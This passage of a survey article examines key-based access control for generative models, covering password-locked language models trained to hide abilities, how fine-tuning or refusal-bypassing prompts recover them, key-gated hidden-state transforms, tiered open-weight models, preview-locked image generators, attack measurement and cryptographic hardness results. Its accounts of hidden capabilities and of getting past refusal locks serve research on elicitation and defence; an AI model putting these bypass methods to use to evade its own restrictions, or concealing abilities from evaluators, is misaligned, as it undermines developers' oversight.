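Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained language models to show certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password. They hid the abilities to check which methods would find them, not to protect anything. AI companies want to know whether their models have dangerous abilities that ordinary tests miss.

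The model is trained to copy a strong model's answers when the prompt contains the password, and a much weaker model's answers when it doesn't. In the programming test, for example, a model with 7 billion parameters imitated one with 1 billion unless the prompt contained the password, so someone without the password would get bad code rather than an error message.

The hidden ability was usually easy to recover. Fine-tuning on a few good worked examples, without the password, often restored most of the performance on tasks with long answers, such as programming and maths. A few examples can be enough because the ability is still in the weights, and training only has to move the model from its weak behaviour to its strong one. Unlocking one subject often unlocked others, even when each had its own password.

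Some conditions made recovery less reliable. Recovering performance on multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information. If the examples contained many mistakes, performance stayed below the level with the password, however many examples the researchers used. They also tried rewarding correct answers instead of supplying examples. This worked well for programming but badly for competition maths, where the locked model rarely produced a correct answer to reward.

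Most of these models had learned the lock late, through fine-tuning. In a toy task, Greenblatt and colleagues also trained tiny networks with the lock from the beginning. Unlocking these networks was still possible, but took two to four times as many examples.

Passwords can also fail when the attacker can only send prompts. *LOCKET* (He, Duddu and Asokan, 2025), which is unrelated to the audio system *LOCKEY*, tested password-locked models that refuse to answer, much like the models in *Identity Lock*. The strongest attack using prompts designed to get round refusals got a reply 68% to 97% of the time, depending on the model and subject. Passwords also worked badly when more than one subject was locked in the same model. With both maths and database queries locked, the model still solved 35% of the maths problems without a password, compared with 40% for the unlocked model.

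Lipeng He and colleagues' own system has no password. The company that hosts the model knows which features each customer has paid for, and attaches small add-ons called adapters that make the model refuse requests for any others. The same attack got a reply from this system at most 5% of the time. The researchers counted any reply without refusal words such as "sorry" as a success, so these figures don't show how many of the answers were correct. The adapters protect the model only while it runs on the host's servers, since someone who stole the files could run the model without them.

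Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, found that a password lock can fail even if the host forbids the password, because misspelled and wrong passwords also unlocked the model. Their alternative is a trained token that users cannot type and that the host removes before deployment. The hidden behaviour stays in the weights, though, and they recovered some of it in two of three models when they had access to the weights.

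Other recent designs control the network's computation instead of its prompt. *No More, No Less* (Rauba, Seputis and colleagues, 2026) lets the host reduce how much of the network's internal computation a request can use. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) trains separate modules for sensitive subjects such as virology, and the host can remove these modules. Neither design relies on a secret that a customer could leak.

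### Scrambling the last hidden state

*Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (Khan, 2025) combines a password with a reversible transform inside the network. The system has three keys, one each for general questions, programming and maths. Each training example appears twice, once with the right key before the question, where the model learns to give the normal answer, and once without a key, where it learns to reply with a block marker.

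The transform acts on the last hidden state, just before the output layer turns it into a score for every token. It shuffles the numbers, flips some of their signs and applies several mirror reflections:

$$T=P\,S\,H_1H_2H_3,\qquad H_i=I-2v_iv_i^{\top}$$

$P$ is the shuffle, $S$ the sign flips, and $H_i$ a reflection along the direction $v_i$. None of these steps loses information, so the inverse $T^{-1}$ restores the hidden state exactly. Without the inverse, the output layer receives scrambled numbers and its scores are meaningless. The server uses a secret to generate a new $T$ for every request, so working out one transform doesn't help with the next.

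Khan fine-tuned two small models and measured their perplexity on Wikipedia text:

| Model | Original | With key | Without key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 25.9 | 31.1 | 1,250,000 |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion parameters) | 24.5 | 29.8 | 988,000 |

Llama 3.2 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so giving every token the same probability would result in a perplexity of about 128,000. The scrambled model does much worse, with a perplexity above a million, because it assigns high probability to wrong tokens.

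Each key unlocked its own subject on at least 91% of prompts and any other subject on at most 10%. Each test had only about 20 items. On school maths, Llama 3.2 scored 94.4% before the changes and 66.7% with the key, a difference of only about five questions. The added code also slowed generation by about 40%.

In normal use, the transform contributes very little. If a request has no key, the server returns the block marker without generating anything. If the key is correct, the inverse cancels the transform. Someone who stole the files could presumably delete the added code, and the output layer would then receive the ordinary hidden state. The only remaining protection would be the trained block response, a kind of password lock that Greenblatt and colleagues could usually undo.

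Khan describes the method as "access control, not cryptographic secrecy of content" and assumes that nobody can bypass the added code or obtain the server's secret. The paper reports no attacks by someone who has the files.

### A secret signal in the hidden states

In *SpanKey*, Yan uses a secret matrix to generate key signals, and also tested the method on GPT-2, an old language model with 124 million parameters. At two points in the network, the key signal $k$ rescales the hidden state $h$:

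$$h'=h\odot(1+\gamma\tanh k)$$

The output of $\tanh$ lies between −1 and 1, so at strength $\gamma=0.5$ the key can raise or lower each number by at most half.

A language model has no place for the "reject" class of Yan's classifiers, so training instead pushes the model to give all tokens similar probabilities when there is no key:

$$L=L_{\text{text}}(\text{correct key})-0.1\,H(\text{no key})$$

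The first term is the usual loss for predicting text. $H$ is the entropy of the model's predictions, which is highest when every token is equally likely. The perplexities were:

| Strength $\gamma$ | Correct key | Wrong key | No key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 13.87 | 13.87 | 13.87 |
| 0.5 | 13.99 | 39,579 | 40,864 |
| 1 | 14.77 | 38,358 | 42,263 |
| 2 | 17.39 | 20,194 | 42,248 |

At the lowest strength, the key has no effect. At strength 1, the model works almost normally with the key, but its perplexity without the key is about 42,000. Doubling the strength to 2 makes authorised text worse and, oddly, lowers the perplexity for wrong keys to about 20,000.

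These gaps show that the lock works against someone who runs the model unchanged with no key or a random one, but they are almost no evidence of how hard the lock is to remove. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so a perplexity of 42,000 means that training came close to its target of equal probabilities for all tokens and the output is nearly random. Text at a perplexity of 20,000 would also be useless, so the higher figure doesn't mean the lock is twice as strong.

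Yan tested attacks with stolen weights only on the small digit classifier, which fine-tuning unlocked. GPT-2 might be easier to unlock this way, since the next word in ordinary text already serves as the label. An attacker could also search, without changing the weights, for a rescaling of the hidden states that makes ordinary text predictable again. This version of GPT-2 has 768 numbers per token in each hidden state, so if one rescaling works for every token, the attacker has to find only 768 numbers at each of the two points. Nobody has reported trying either attack on the language model. Yan makes no cryptographic claims for the method.

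### One set of weights, two models

*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes Tiered Language Models, which are designed to be released openly. Anyone can download all the weights and run the public model. Someone with the secret key can rearrange the same weights into a private model with additional abilities.

The key is a list of swaps, each exchanging two matching parts from different layers. Each part is either an attention head, which brings in information from earlier words, or a single neuron with its incoming and outgoing connections. The swaps move weights without changing their values. In the smaller of the two models, which has 180 million parameters, the key swaps 2 pairs of heads and 878 pairs of neurons, together about 5% of the parameters.

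The key can be very small because it contains no weights, unlike the key in *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free*, which supplies the true values of altered parameters. The researchers calculate that the key for their larger model, which has 650 million parameters, would fit in about 13 kilobytes.

An owner can't add this kind of key to a finished model, because its layers depend on every part being in the right place. Random swaps affecting 5% of the parameters in Qwen3-8B, an ordinary language model, lowered its score on a general-knowledge test from 74.7% to 50.8%. A model has to be trained with both arrangements of its parameters from the start.

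In the first stage, public English text goes through both arrangements, giving a public loss $L_{\text{pub}}$ and a keyed loss $L_{\text{key}}$. If $S$ stands for the parameters that the key moves and $R$ for the rest, training adjusts them along these gradients:

$$S:\ \nabla L_{\text{key}}\qquad\qquad R:\ \tfrac12\nabla L_{\text{pub}}+\tfrac12\nabla L_{\text{key}}$$

The public loss never adjusts $S$, so the public model can improve only by relying on $R$. This prepares it for the second stage, in which $S$ changes again.

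The second stage adds the private abilities. The researchers freeze $R$ and train only $S$, in the keyed arrangement, on private data. But the public model also contains $S$, so they add a penalty for any change in its behaviour on public text:

$$L=L_{\text{private}}+0.1\;\text{KL}\!\left(p_{\text{pub}}^{\text{before}}\,\|\,p_{\text{pub}}^{\text{now}}\right)$$

The KL term measures how far the public model's token probabilities have moved from where they were at the end of the first stage.

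Running both arrangements at every step roughly doubles the computation in the first stage. Running the keyed one only every twentieth step reduces the extra computation to about 5%, and the keyed model is nearly as good. The public model also takes about 6% more steps than an ordinary model to reach the same loss. If both figures apply at once, the total overhead is about 11%.

### What the key unlocks

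El Feghali and colleagues tried three kinds of private training:

| Private data | Model size | With key | Without key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish text | 650 million | Steady improvement in Spanish | No improvement |
| Instructions and answers | 650 million | Over 85% win rate | About 15% win rate |
| 400 invented biographies | 180 million | Every fact recalled | No facts recalled |

In the Spanish test, the public and keyed models both kept their English about as good as before. The keyed model also learned Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on the same data. In one example, a smaller model given the beginning of a Spanish sentence continued in English in its public arrangement and in Spanish in its keyed arrangement.

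The instruction-following scores are harder to interpret. Another language model judged the answers, and the win rates of the keyed and public models both started near 50% and ended near 85% and 15%, respectively. Since the two rates add up to about 100%, the judge was probably comparing the two models with each other. If so, the scores show that the keyed model follows instructions much better than the public one, which wasn't trained to follow them, but not how the keyed model would compare with an ordinary chatbot.

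An owner can also create several levels of access. In a test with three keys, the first key unlocked German, the first two together unlocked German and Turkish, and all three unlocked German, Turkish and Spanish. The public model's loss on English changed by less than 0.005.

Spanish and invented biographies stand in for abilities that an owner would want to restrict, such as advanced virology, which the researchers couldn't test because models this small can't do it. A dangerous skill may also draw on general knowledge that the public model needs, which would make the skill harder to separate from that knowledge than one language is from another.

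### Attacks on the rearranged weights

The researchers tested three attacks on the model that had memorised the biographies. In the first, the attacker had half of the biographies and fine-tuned the public model on them. The model learned that half perfectly but recalled nothing from the other half, even after 100 passes through the data. A model that had not been trained on any of the biographies beforehand gave the same result.

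This result is probably better than a password lock would give. If the public model had known the facts and only learned not to state them, training it on half of them should have brought back some of the others. But El Feghali and colleagues also contrast their result with how easily password-locked models are unlocked, and those models were hiding skills. A few example programs can restore a general ability to program, but learning one person's salary doesn't help a model recover another's. A fairer comparison would hide a skill and check whether the public model relearns it from fewer examples than a model that never had it. El Feghali and colleagues don't report such a test for Spanish or for following instructions.

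In the second attack, the attacker knows some of the correct swaps. When a random selection of the correct swaps was applied, the model gave almost no correct answers until the selection included more than 90% of the key. An attacker who builds the key one swap at a time would therefore see almost no progress for most of the search, at least if they measure progress by recalled facts.

Loss on public text may be a more informative measure. The first stage of training made the complete keyed arrangement good at ordinary English, so an attacker could use this loss to judge each guess without any private data. If the loss starts to fall well before the key is complete, it could guide a search. The researchers don't report how it changes as the key becomes more complete.

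The third attack tries to identify the swapped neurons by their weights, since private training leaves many of them with smaller weights than their neighbours. An attacker who knows how many neurons the key moves, and picks that many with the smallest weights, gets about 54% of them right. The attacker still has to work out which neuron swaps with which, and 878 pairs allow up to about $10^{2467}$ possible pairings, far too many to find the right one by blind guessing.

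A guided search for the key might be feasible, since AprilPyone and Kiya's swap-by-swap attack succeeded against an image classifier with even more possible keys. Nobody has reported an equivalent attack on a Tiered Language Model. El Feghali and colleagues say they have not tested structured searches for the key, and they offer no cryptographic proof that such a search would fail.

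## What can a user without the key still obtain?

Without the key, and without bypassing the restriction, a user may get noise, a damaged picture, a deliberate preview, a black or warning image, or a weaker model that is still useful, depending on the scheme.

| Output without the key | Example | Purpose it suits | What it still gives away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Tanaka and Nakamura | Preventing misuse, deterring theft | Sometimes a visible face; hints about the key |
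| Damaged picture | Gai and colleagues | Deterring theft, if the damage is severe | Most of the picture |
| Preview | Fangming Shi and colleagues | Sales trial | Composition, colours, whether the prompt worked |
| Black or warning image | Qin and colleagues | Preventing misuse, deterring theft | That a lock exists; an obvious sign when a guess works |
| Weaker public model | El Feghali and colleagues | Open release with restricted extras | All the public abilities, and weights to build on |

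The damaged picture is the hardest output to justify. It does little to prevent misuse, because a fraudster can tolerate slightly odd colours. It is also a poor preview, because nobody has decided how much it should reveal.

A preview has to reveal something about the full-quality output, or it wouldn't persuade anyone to buy. A trial user can make twenty previews, choose the best composition and pay for only that one. This is as convenient for someone who plans to restore the preview instead of paying as it is for an honest customer.

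Noise and black images both hide the picture, but they give different feedback to someone guessing keys. Noise may gradually clear as the guesses improve. A black image may not change until a guess is nearly right, but success is then so obvious that a program can check guesses without anyone looking at the images.

### One prompt, three kinds of picture

Fangming Shi and colleagues designed their November 2026 scheme for sales trials. The server adds special words from a 17-word vocabulary to a customer's description. One is a trigger word, and each of the other 16 stands for a different group of four bits.

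| Access | Prompt the model receives | Picture |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Trigger, 12 watermark words, description | Clear, with a hidden customer number |
| Preview | Trigger, description | Blurred |
| None | Description | Black |

The 48-bit customer number consists of twelve four-bit words. The researchers tried seven ways of dividing it. With four words, the vocabulary had 4,096 entries and the watermark reader recovered 49.5% of the bits, no better than guessing. With 48 one-bit words, it recovered 93%, but the longer prefix changed the pictures more.

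In the first of two training stages, a separate network turns the customer number into a faint pattern and adds it to the latent of a training picture. The denoiser receives a noisy version of this marked latent and the special words, and learns to predict the same noise that the original denoiser predicts for the unmarked latent. So it learns not to treat the pattern as noise and remove it.

The second stage trains the decoder to produce the three kinds of picture. A small network called TokenParseNet reads the prompt's token numbers and estimates the probability $q_s$ that the prompt belongs to each access level $s$. The system has a learned set of filter settings $T_{s,\ell}$ for each level, at each of two places $\ell$ in the decoder, and mixes them:

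$$\vartheta_\ell=\sum_s q_s\,T_{s,\ell}$$

The decoder applies an extra image filter with the settings $\vartheta_\ell$ and adds the result to its own features. If TokenParseNet assigns all probability to one access level, the mixture is that level's settings.

If $D_0$ is the original decoder and $z$ the latent, the target picture $y$ is

$$y=\begin{cases}D_0(z) & \text{full access}\\ \text{Blur}(D_0(z)) & \text{preview}\\ \text{black} & \text{no access}\end{cases}$$

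For full access, $z$ already contains the watermark. The main loss is the average absolute pixel difference between the decoder's output and $y$. For full-access pictures, the loss also includes an LPIPS term, which rewards fine detail. A third term trains TokenParseNet to recognise the access level.

The researchers also retrained many of the decoder's own filters. When they trained only the added modules, full-access pictures matched the original decoder's almost exactly (65.6 decibels), but the previews were less blurred and the "black" pictures were not uniformly black. Retraining the filters as well lowered the PSNR of the "black" pictures only from 6.7 to 6.6 decibels, but raised their FID from 147 to 562.

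The watermark reader recovered 97.9% of the bits from full-access pictures, and 90.1% after distortions such as compression and blurring.

A thief with the whole system could get clear pictures at any access level by using the original, public Stable Diffusion decoder, which made the reference pictures for the quality scores. Bypassing only the added modules leaves the pictures blurred, because the decoder's retrained filters remain. A trial user who has only a prompt box can't change the decoder, so they get only the preview.

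### Restoring a preview

Fangming Shi and colleagues tried to restore blurred previews with four existing programs. Together, these cover super-resolution, denoising and blind restoration, which repairs an image without the user specifying the kind of damage.

| Picture | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred preview | 21.5 | 0.631 | 0.666 | 104.9 |
| Real-ESRGAN | 21.5 | 0.627 | 0.659 | 110.2 |
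| SwinIR | 21.9 | 0.637 | 0.575 | 86.1 |
| Restormer | 21.5 | 0.628 | 0.677 | 109.3 |
| DiffBIR | 22.5 | 0.642 | 0.554 | 76.1 |

The restored examples in the paper are still visibly blurred, which is the best evidence that the previews resist restoration programs. DiffBIR, the most successful program, raised PSNR by 0.9 decibels, which corresponds to about 20% less squared error. The researchers also point out that this is a gain of only 4.39%, but a percentage of decibels means little because the scale is logarithmic.

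DiffBIR's FID of 76 doesn't show that its pictures are unusable either, because good pictures can score in the seventies. The system's own full-access pictures are clear and score 71 against those of the unmodified Stable Diffusion model. The two scores use different reference pictures, so they don't show that DiffBIR's results look as good as full access.

PSNR also falls when a restored picture differs from the withheld one, even if a trial user would be just as happy with the restored one. Many sharp pictures would look the same after blurring, so a user can't tell from the preview which of them the server withheld.

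Suppose $X$ is the withheld picture, $Y$ the preview, and $X'$ a sharp picture drawn at random from all those that fit the preview, in proportion to how likely each one is. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|X-X'\|^2=2\,\mathbb{E}\,\|X-\mathbb{E}[X\mid Y]\|^2$$

The average of all the possible sharp pictures, $\mathbb{E}[X\mid Y]$, is blurry. Its expected squared error is half that of the sharp picture, or about 3 decibels lower. A program that always made a completely convincing photograph would therefore score worse on this measure than one that returned the blurry average.

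General-purpose image editors make this a practical problem. Sun, Yin and Dong (2026), in *Can Nano Banana 2 Replace Traditional Image Restoration Models?*, asked 20 people to rate restorations of 20 damaged images. Google's Nano Banana 2 received the highest average score, ahead of DiffBIR and three other restoration programs. It exaggerated textures, shifted colours and sometimes added objects or people, but the raters rarely penalised these changes.

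The editor's behaviour depended on the prompt. One prompt that didn't ask it to preserve the original content scored best on measures that judge a picture by itself and worst on measures that compare it with the original. Across 35 test images, prompts of this kind produced an average of two serious content changes, compared with 0.5 when the prompt asked for fidelity.

*Is Nano Banana Pro a Low-Level Vision All-Rounder?* (Zuo, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in a related model, which often gave overcast scenes a vivid blue sky when asked to remove haze. That change would ruin a picture meant as evidence, but it might improve a holiday advertisement. Invented detail is a bigger problem for a customer who needs a particular face or exact lettering.

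Neither study used previews from a locked model, and Sun and colleagues found that serious changes were especially common in heavily damaged images. Still, an owner checking whether previews are safe should test them with both a current editor and dedicated restoration programs. An attacker could also train a restorer for the exact blur, since blurring ordinary photographs the same way would supply as many training pairs as needed.

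A user could use some previews without restoring them, for example as small icons, because a picture that looks blurred at 512 pixels across may look sharp enough at 64. The preview also contains no customer number, because the provider adds watermark words only for full access. If a trial user restored a preview, the provider therefore couldn't use this watermark to trace it to them.

Fangming Shi and colleagues also trained decoders to make monochrome previews, previews with fewer colours, and outline drawings. They showed that the decoders could imitate these effects, but tested restoration only on the blurred version. A monochrome preview looks particularly risky because it keeps most of the detail. Some users would accept it as it is, and others could add colour with existing software.

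### How a bad average can hide good pictures

FID scores a set of pictures as a whole, but a user without the key may need only one good picture. Suppose a lock produces noise in 95% of attempts and a perfect picture in the other 5%. The set's average features lie 5% of the way from those of noise to those of real pictures, so the part of FID that measures the squared distance between averages falls to $0.95^2$, or about 90%, of its value for pure noise. If pure noise scored 300 and that part made up the whole score, this lock would still score about 271, even though it would give the user about five perfect pictures in every hundred attempts.

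In the wrong-key test of Tanaka and Nakamura's noise mask, the face detector found a face in about three of the 320 images. These detections may be false positives caused by the grain or recognisable portraits, and the FID can't distinguish the two.

A locked model can also have a poor FID for reasons that don't make its images less useful to a user without the key. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) notes that the score combines quality and variety in one number. A model that made the same excellent portrait every time would score badly for lack of variety, but one portrait might be all a fraudster needs. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) cites earlier work in which FID underrated diffusion models' face images compared with human judgements.

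FID can also be wrong in the other direction, because its features come from a network trained to recognise objects. *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) explains that such training encourages the network to ignore differences in texture and sharpness, which people notice. Yang and colleagues optimised a generator for scores based on these features, and the scores improved greatly but the pictures did not look better.

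Researchers could also measure precision, which estimates the share of generated pictures that fall among real ones in the feature space. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) describes precision as a way to separate the quality of individual samples from the variety of the whole set. Precision is closer to what a thief cares about, though it still depends on how a network measures similarity.

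### Measuring what is left

A fair test would allow the attacker many attempts and judge the best result. If each attempt has probability $p$ of giving a usable picture, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

In Qin and colleagues' preliminary text-to-image test, 3.3% of unauthorised requests produced good images on one model. At that rate, 21 attempts would give a better than even chance of at least one good image, and 100 would give about a 97% chance. But those successes may have come from a few easy prompts, so the test should repeat each prompt with many random seeds and report how many prompts eventually produce a usable image.

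A test should use as many attempts as the attacker could make. A trial account may have a daily limit, but someone with a downloaded model does not. Even if a test of 500 independent outputs finds no usable pictures, the true rate could still be about 0.6% (the upper end of a 95% confidence range). At that rate, someone with the downloaded model would get about 60 usable pictures from 10,000 attempts.

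People should then judge whether the results are useful for the purpose the lock is meant to prevent. To test whether the lock protects sales, the owner could show potential customers a restored preview beside the paid picture and ask how much extra they would pay for the paid one. To test whether it prevents fraud, the owner could show viewers the restored picture at phone size, mixed with real photographs, and ask which ones they believe are real.

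The judges should see the results of attacks as well as the untouched output. Attacks on previews should use the best available restorers, including editors that invent detail. Attacks on a stolen model should fine-tune it with several amounts of data and computation, because a single amount can't show how little is enough to defeat the protection. Each result should be compared with a new model trained with the same amounts of data and computation, as Qin and colleagues did, and with the best model the attacker could download.

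### Taking another model instead

A user without the key doesn't have to attack the lock, and can use a different model. Let $Q_{\text{key}}$ be the usefulness of the locked model with its key, $Q_{\text{left}}$ the best result that a user can get from it without the key, and $Q_{\text{free}}$ that of the best freely available model. For a particular user and task, the key protects at most

$$Q_{\text{key}}-\max(Q_{\text{left}},\,Q_{\text{free}})$$

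If a free model is as good as the locked one, this value is zero or less however strong the lock is, because even a perfect lock removes only $Q_{\text{left}}$ from the comparison.

For language models, the difference is fairly small. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on an index that combines several benchmarks. On 3 December 2026, the best downloadable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a publicly available closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American downloadable model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The calculation excludes private models, which may have reached the same scores sooner.

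Other estimates are somewhat larger. The research group Epoch AI found an average gap of four months in 2026, using its own index and data up to about May. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates the gap at roughly four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. The gap on private benchmarks may be a better guide for an owner whose customers have unusual tasks, since developers can't tune their models to questions they haven't seen.

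Such short gaps also limit how long a lock is useful. If a free model will match the locked one in three months, an attack that takes six months to develop does the owner little harm.

There is no equivalent estimate in days for image models, but good free models exist. *Alibaba claims new Qwen Image 2.1 AI model beats Google Nano Banana* (Martindale, 2026) describes a downloadable model that makes a picture in under 30 seconds on a home graphics card. In November, H3-Image ranked first among downloadable models for both generating and editing images in Artificial Analysis's rankings, which are based on users' votes between pairs of pictures (ifanr, *MiniMax H3-Image 发布后，登顶AA文生图、图像编辑开放权重双榜*, 2026). Closed models may still be better. OpenAI's model took the top two places in an Artificial Analysis ranking in September (24/7 Wall St., *GPT Images 2.5 tops the image quality charts*, 2026).

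The prompt-word scheme is hard to assess commercially because it is built on Stable Diffusion 1.5, a 2022 model that anyone can download. H3-Image can make pictures of 4,096 by 4,096 pixels, which is 64 times the pixel count of the scheme's full-access pictures. A real provider would presumably lock a much better model, and the experiment can't show how much customers would pay for it.

Free models can also make a preview more useful. MiniMax says its free model H3-Image can edit pictures and use them as references for new ones. A trial user could give it a blurred preview and the original prompt and ask for a clear version. The preview would supply the composition and colours, and the free model would add the detail. A fair test of previews should include this attack and compare the result with what the free model makes from the prompt alone, to show how much the preview contributed.

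The best free model matters even more for preventing misuse. Locking a face generator does little against fake portraits if fraudsters can download another generator that makes convincing ones. A lock could still help if the locked model can do something that free models can't, such as imitate a particular person's voice from private recordings. A general ranking of models would not measure that advantage, so the owner would have to test the free models on the same voice.

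## Can a key make good samples provably out of reach?

A key can make good samples provably out of reach for some distributions that researchers constructed for the purpose, provided that certain cryptographic problems are as hard as they seem. Nobody has such a proof for a model that makes useful pictures or text.

### What a proof would have to show

The definition by Gai and colleagues covers someone who runs the locked model with a wrong key. A proof has to cover every program that an attacker might write. Let $P$ be everything the owner publishes, such as weights, code and sample outputs. Let $\lambda$ be a security parameter that the owner can increase, such as the length of the key. The lock is secure if, for every efficient attacker $A$,

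$$\Pr\left[\,Q(A(P))\ge\tau\,\right]\le\text{negl}(\lambda)$$

"Efficient" means the attacker's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of $\lambda$. "Negligible" means the probability eventually falls below $1/\lambda^c$ for every $c$. Authorised users must still be able to reach $\tau$ with the key.

The quality measure $Q$ must not reward copying, because an attacker could otherwise return one of the published samples. The output must be new or answer a prompt the attacker has not seen. The task must also be hard for someone who ignores the locked model and uses a free one, which rules out locking an ordinary face generator.

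This definition describes what happens as $\lambda$ grows, not how safe a particular key is. Cryptographers therefore also give concrete bounds, under which no attacker who runs for $t$ steps succeeds with probability $\varepsilon$ or more.

### Why a 128-bit key does not settle the matter

An attacker who makes a trillion guesses a second for ten years has about one chance in $10^{18}$ of finding a 128-bit key, but that calculation covers only guessing. If a program checks the key and then runs an ordinary image model, an attacker who deletes the check gets full-quality pictures every time, however long the key is.

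A learned gate is harder to delete, but an attacker may still not need the key. Fine-tuning removed the gate in *GoodDiffusion* without recovering a signature, and an attacker could probably bypass the 128-bit key in *PCDiff* by using the public decoder.

Even well-designed cryptography can be less secure than the number of possible secrets suggests. An example is the computational Diffie–Hellman problem, on which *A computational phase transition for learning-to-sample from Ising models* (Risteski and Vuong, 2026) bases a security proof. The problem uses a set of $p$ elements with a form of multiplication. The attacker receives a random element $g$ and the powers $g^\alpha$ and $g^\beta$, but not the exponents, and must compute $g^{\alpha\beta}$.

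A random answer is right with probability $1/p$, but an attacker who uses only the multiplication rule can succeed with probability around $t^2/p$ after $t$ steps. If $p$ is about $2^{128}$, the attack takes roughly $2^{64}$ steps. A thousand computers, each doing a billion steps a second, would finish it in about seven months. To make the attack take $2^{128}$ steps, the designer needs a $p$ of about $2^{256}$.

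### A distribution that only the key holder can sample

Digital signatures are a simple example of samples that are easy to check but hard to make. The signer has a private key for signing messages, and everyone else has a public key for checking the signatures. Let the target distribution be a random message with a valid signature. The signer samples from it by choosing a message at random and signing it. Anyone can check the signature, so $Q$ can be 1 for a valid pair and 0 for an invalid one.

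Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest set a demanding standard for signature schemes in *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks* (1988). An attacker who can get signatures on any messages they like, choosing each one after seeing the earlier signatures, must still be unable to sign a new message. If a scheme meets this standard, no efficient program can produce fresh samples from the target distribution without the private key, because such a program could forge signatures.

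In a small example of the RSA signature scheme, the public key is the pair of numbers 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. To sign the message 4, the signer computes $4^7$ and keeps the remainder after division by 33, which is 16. Anyone can check the signature by computing $16^3=4096$ and confirming that the remainder after division by 33 is the message, 4.

Real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, so that nobody can work out the private key from the public one. But this simple version still fails, because an attacker can make valid pairs without the private key. The attacker can choose the signature first, say 5, and compute $5^3=125$, which leaves a remainder of 26. The message 26 with the signature 5 is then a valid pair. If the attacker chooses signatures at random, the messages are random too, so the attacker samples from exactly the target distribution.

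Practical schemes avoid this problem by signing a scrambled summary of the message, called a hash. An attacker who starts by choosing a signature can work out the matching hash, but still has to find a message that produces it. Bellare and Rogaway proved in *The Exact Security of Digital Signatures* (1996) that a scheme of this kind is secure if the hash function is ideal and RSA is hard to invert.

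De, Diakonikolas and Servedio, in *Inverse problems in approximate uniform generation* (2012), extended the idea to other distributions. They used signatures to show that generating more solutions to a set of simple logical conditions can be infeasible, even for someone who has many random solutions. They also gave an example based on message authentication codes, which use one secret key to both create and check a tag. In this example, sampling is easy for anyone who has the checking function but infeasible for someone who has seen only samples. This type of proof can apply to an attacker who collects a model's outputs, but it fails if the attacker also has a file containing the checking function.

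### Ising models just beyond the easy range

Risteski and Vuong built the signature example into an Ising model, a standard distribution from physics. It describes $N$ switches, each set to $+1$ or $-1$:

$$p(x)\propto\exp\left(\tfrac12\,x^{\top}Jx+h^{\top}x\right)$$

The matrix $J$ determines how strongly each pair of switches tends to agree or disagree, and $h$ biases each switch toward one position. Anyone who has $J$ and $h$ can compute how much more likely one configuration is than another, but generating likely configurations can be much harder.

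The difficulty of sampling depends on the gap between the largest and smallest eigenvalues of $J$, which measures how strongly the switches can act together. When the gap is below 1, known algorithms sample efficiently, so no key could restrict access to such a model once $J$ and $h$ were public. For any $\gamma>1$, however close to 1, Risteski and Vuong constructed models with a gap between 1 and $\gamma$ and proved that no efficient algorithm can reliably produce fresh, typical samples from them, even when given $J$, $h$ and many examples.

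The construction starts with a circuit that checks signatures. The circuit consists of NAND gates, whose output is "off" only when both inputs are "on". Each input bit and each gate's output becomes a switch. A gate with inputs $a$ and $b$ and output $c$ adds $w$ times the following amount to the exponent:

$$-ab-2c(a+b)+a+b+2c$$

This equals 3 if the output is correct, and $-1$ or $-9$ if it is wrong. Each wrong gate therefore makes a configuration at least $e^{4w}$ times less likely. Further terms fix the public key and raise the probability of configurations in which the last gate accepts the signature. If $w$ is large enough, almost all the probability falls on valid message-signature pairs.

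These connections are far too strong for a model near the threshold. Risteski and Vuong therefore replace each switch with a large group of weakly connected switches and use the group's majority vote as the original switch's value. This lets them bring the gap as close to 1 as they like while keeping the samples about as hard to produce.

The proof turns any successful sampler into a forger. The forger computes $J$ and $h$ from the public key, asks the signer to sign random messages, and converts the signed messages into example configurations. It gives $J$, $h$ and the examples to the sampler. If the sampler returns a typical configuration with a new message, the forger can read off a valid signature that the signer never made. For Risteski and Vuong's signature scheme, such a forger could solve the Diffie–Hellman problem.

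An efficient sampler must therefore either memorise or hallucinate, except with negligible probability. Memorising means returning a configuration whose message was already in the examples, and hallucinating means returning one that the true model would almost never produce. Flipping a few switches in an example doesn't count as producing a new sample if the majority votes still give the same message.

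Risteski and Vuong's construction fits the definition of a secure lock, although they present the result as one about learning rather than access control. The key holder can sign a random message, calculate the output of every gate and then fill in the groups of switches. The proof gives an efficient way to do the last step. An outsider can have all the parameters because they describe how to check a sample, not how to make one.

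The result depends on the Diffie–Hellman assumption, which is standard but unproven and which a large quantum computer would break. It also applies to a randomly generated public key, so a few keys could still be weak. The construction also needs an enormous number of switches. By the paper's formula, this number grows roughly as the twelfth power of the size of the checking circuit, so a circuit of only 1,000 bits and gates would need about $10^{36}$ switches, before constants and logarithmic factors.

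### Structure hidden in Gaussian noise

Song (2024), in *Cryptographic Hardness of Score Estimation*, studied a problem closer to how diffusion models work. (This is not the Song behind the classifier credentials.) The score of a distribution is the gradient of its log-probability, and it shows which way to move a point to make it more likely. A diffusion model's noise prediction is an estimate of the score in another form:

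$$\text{score}(x_t)\approx-\frac{\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}$$

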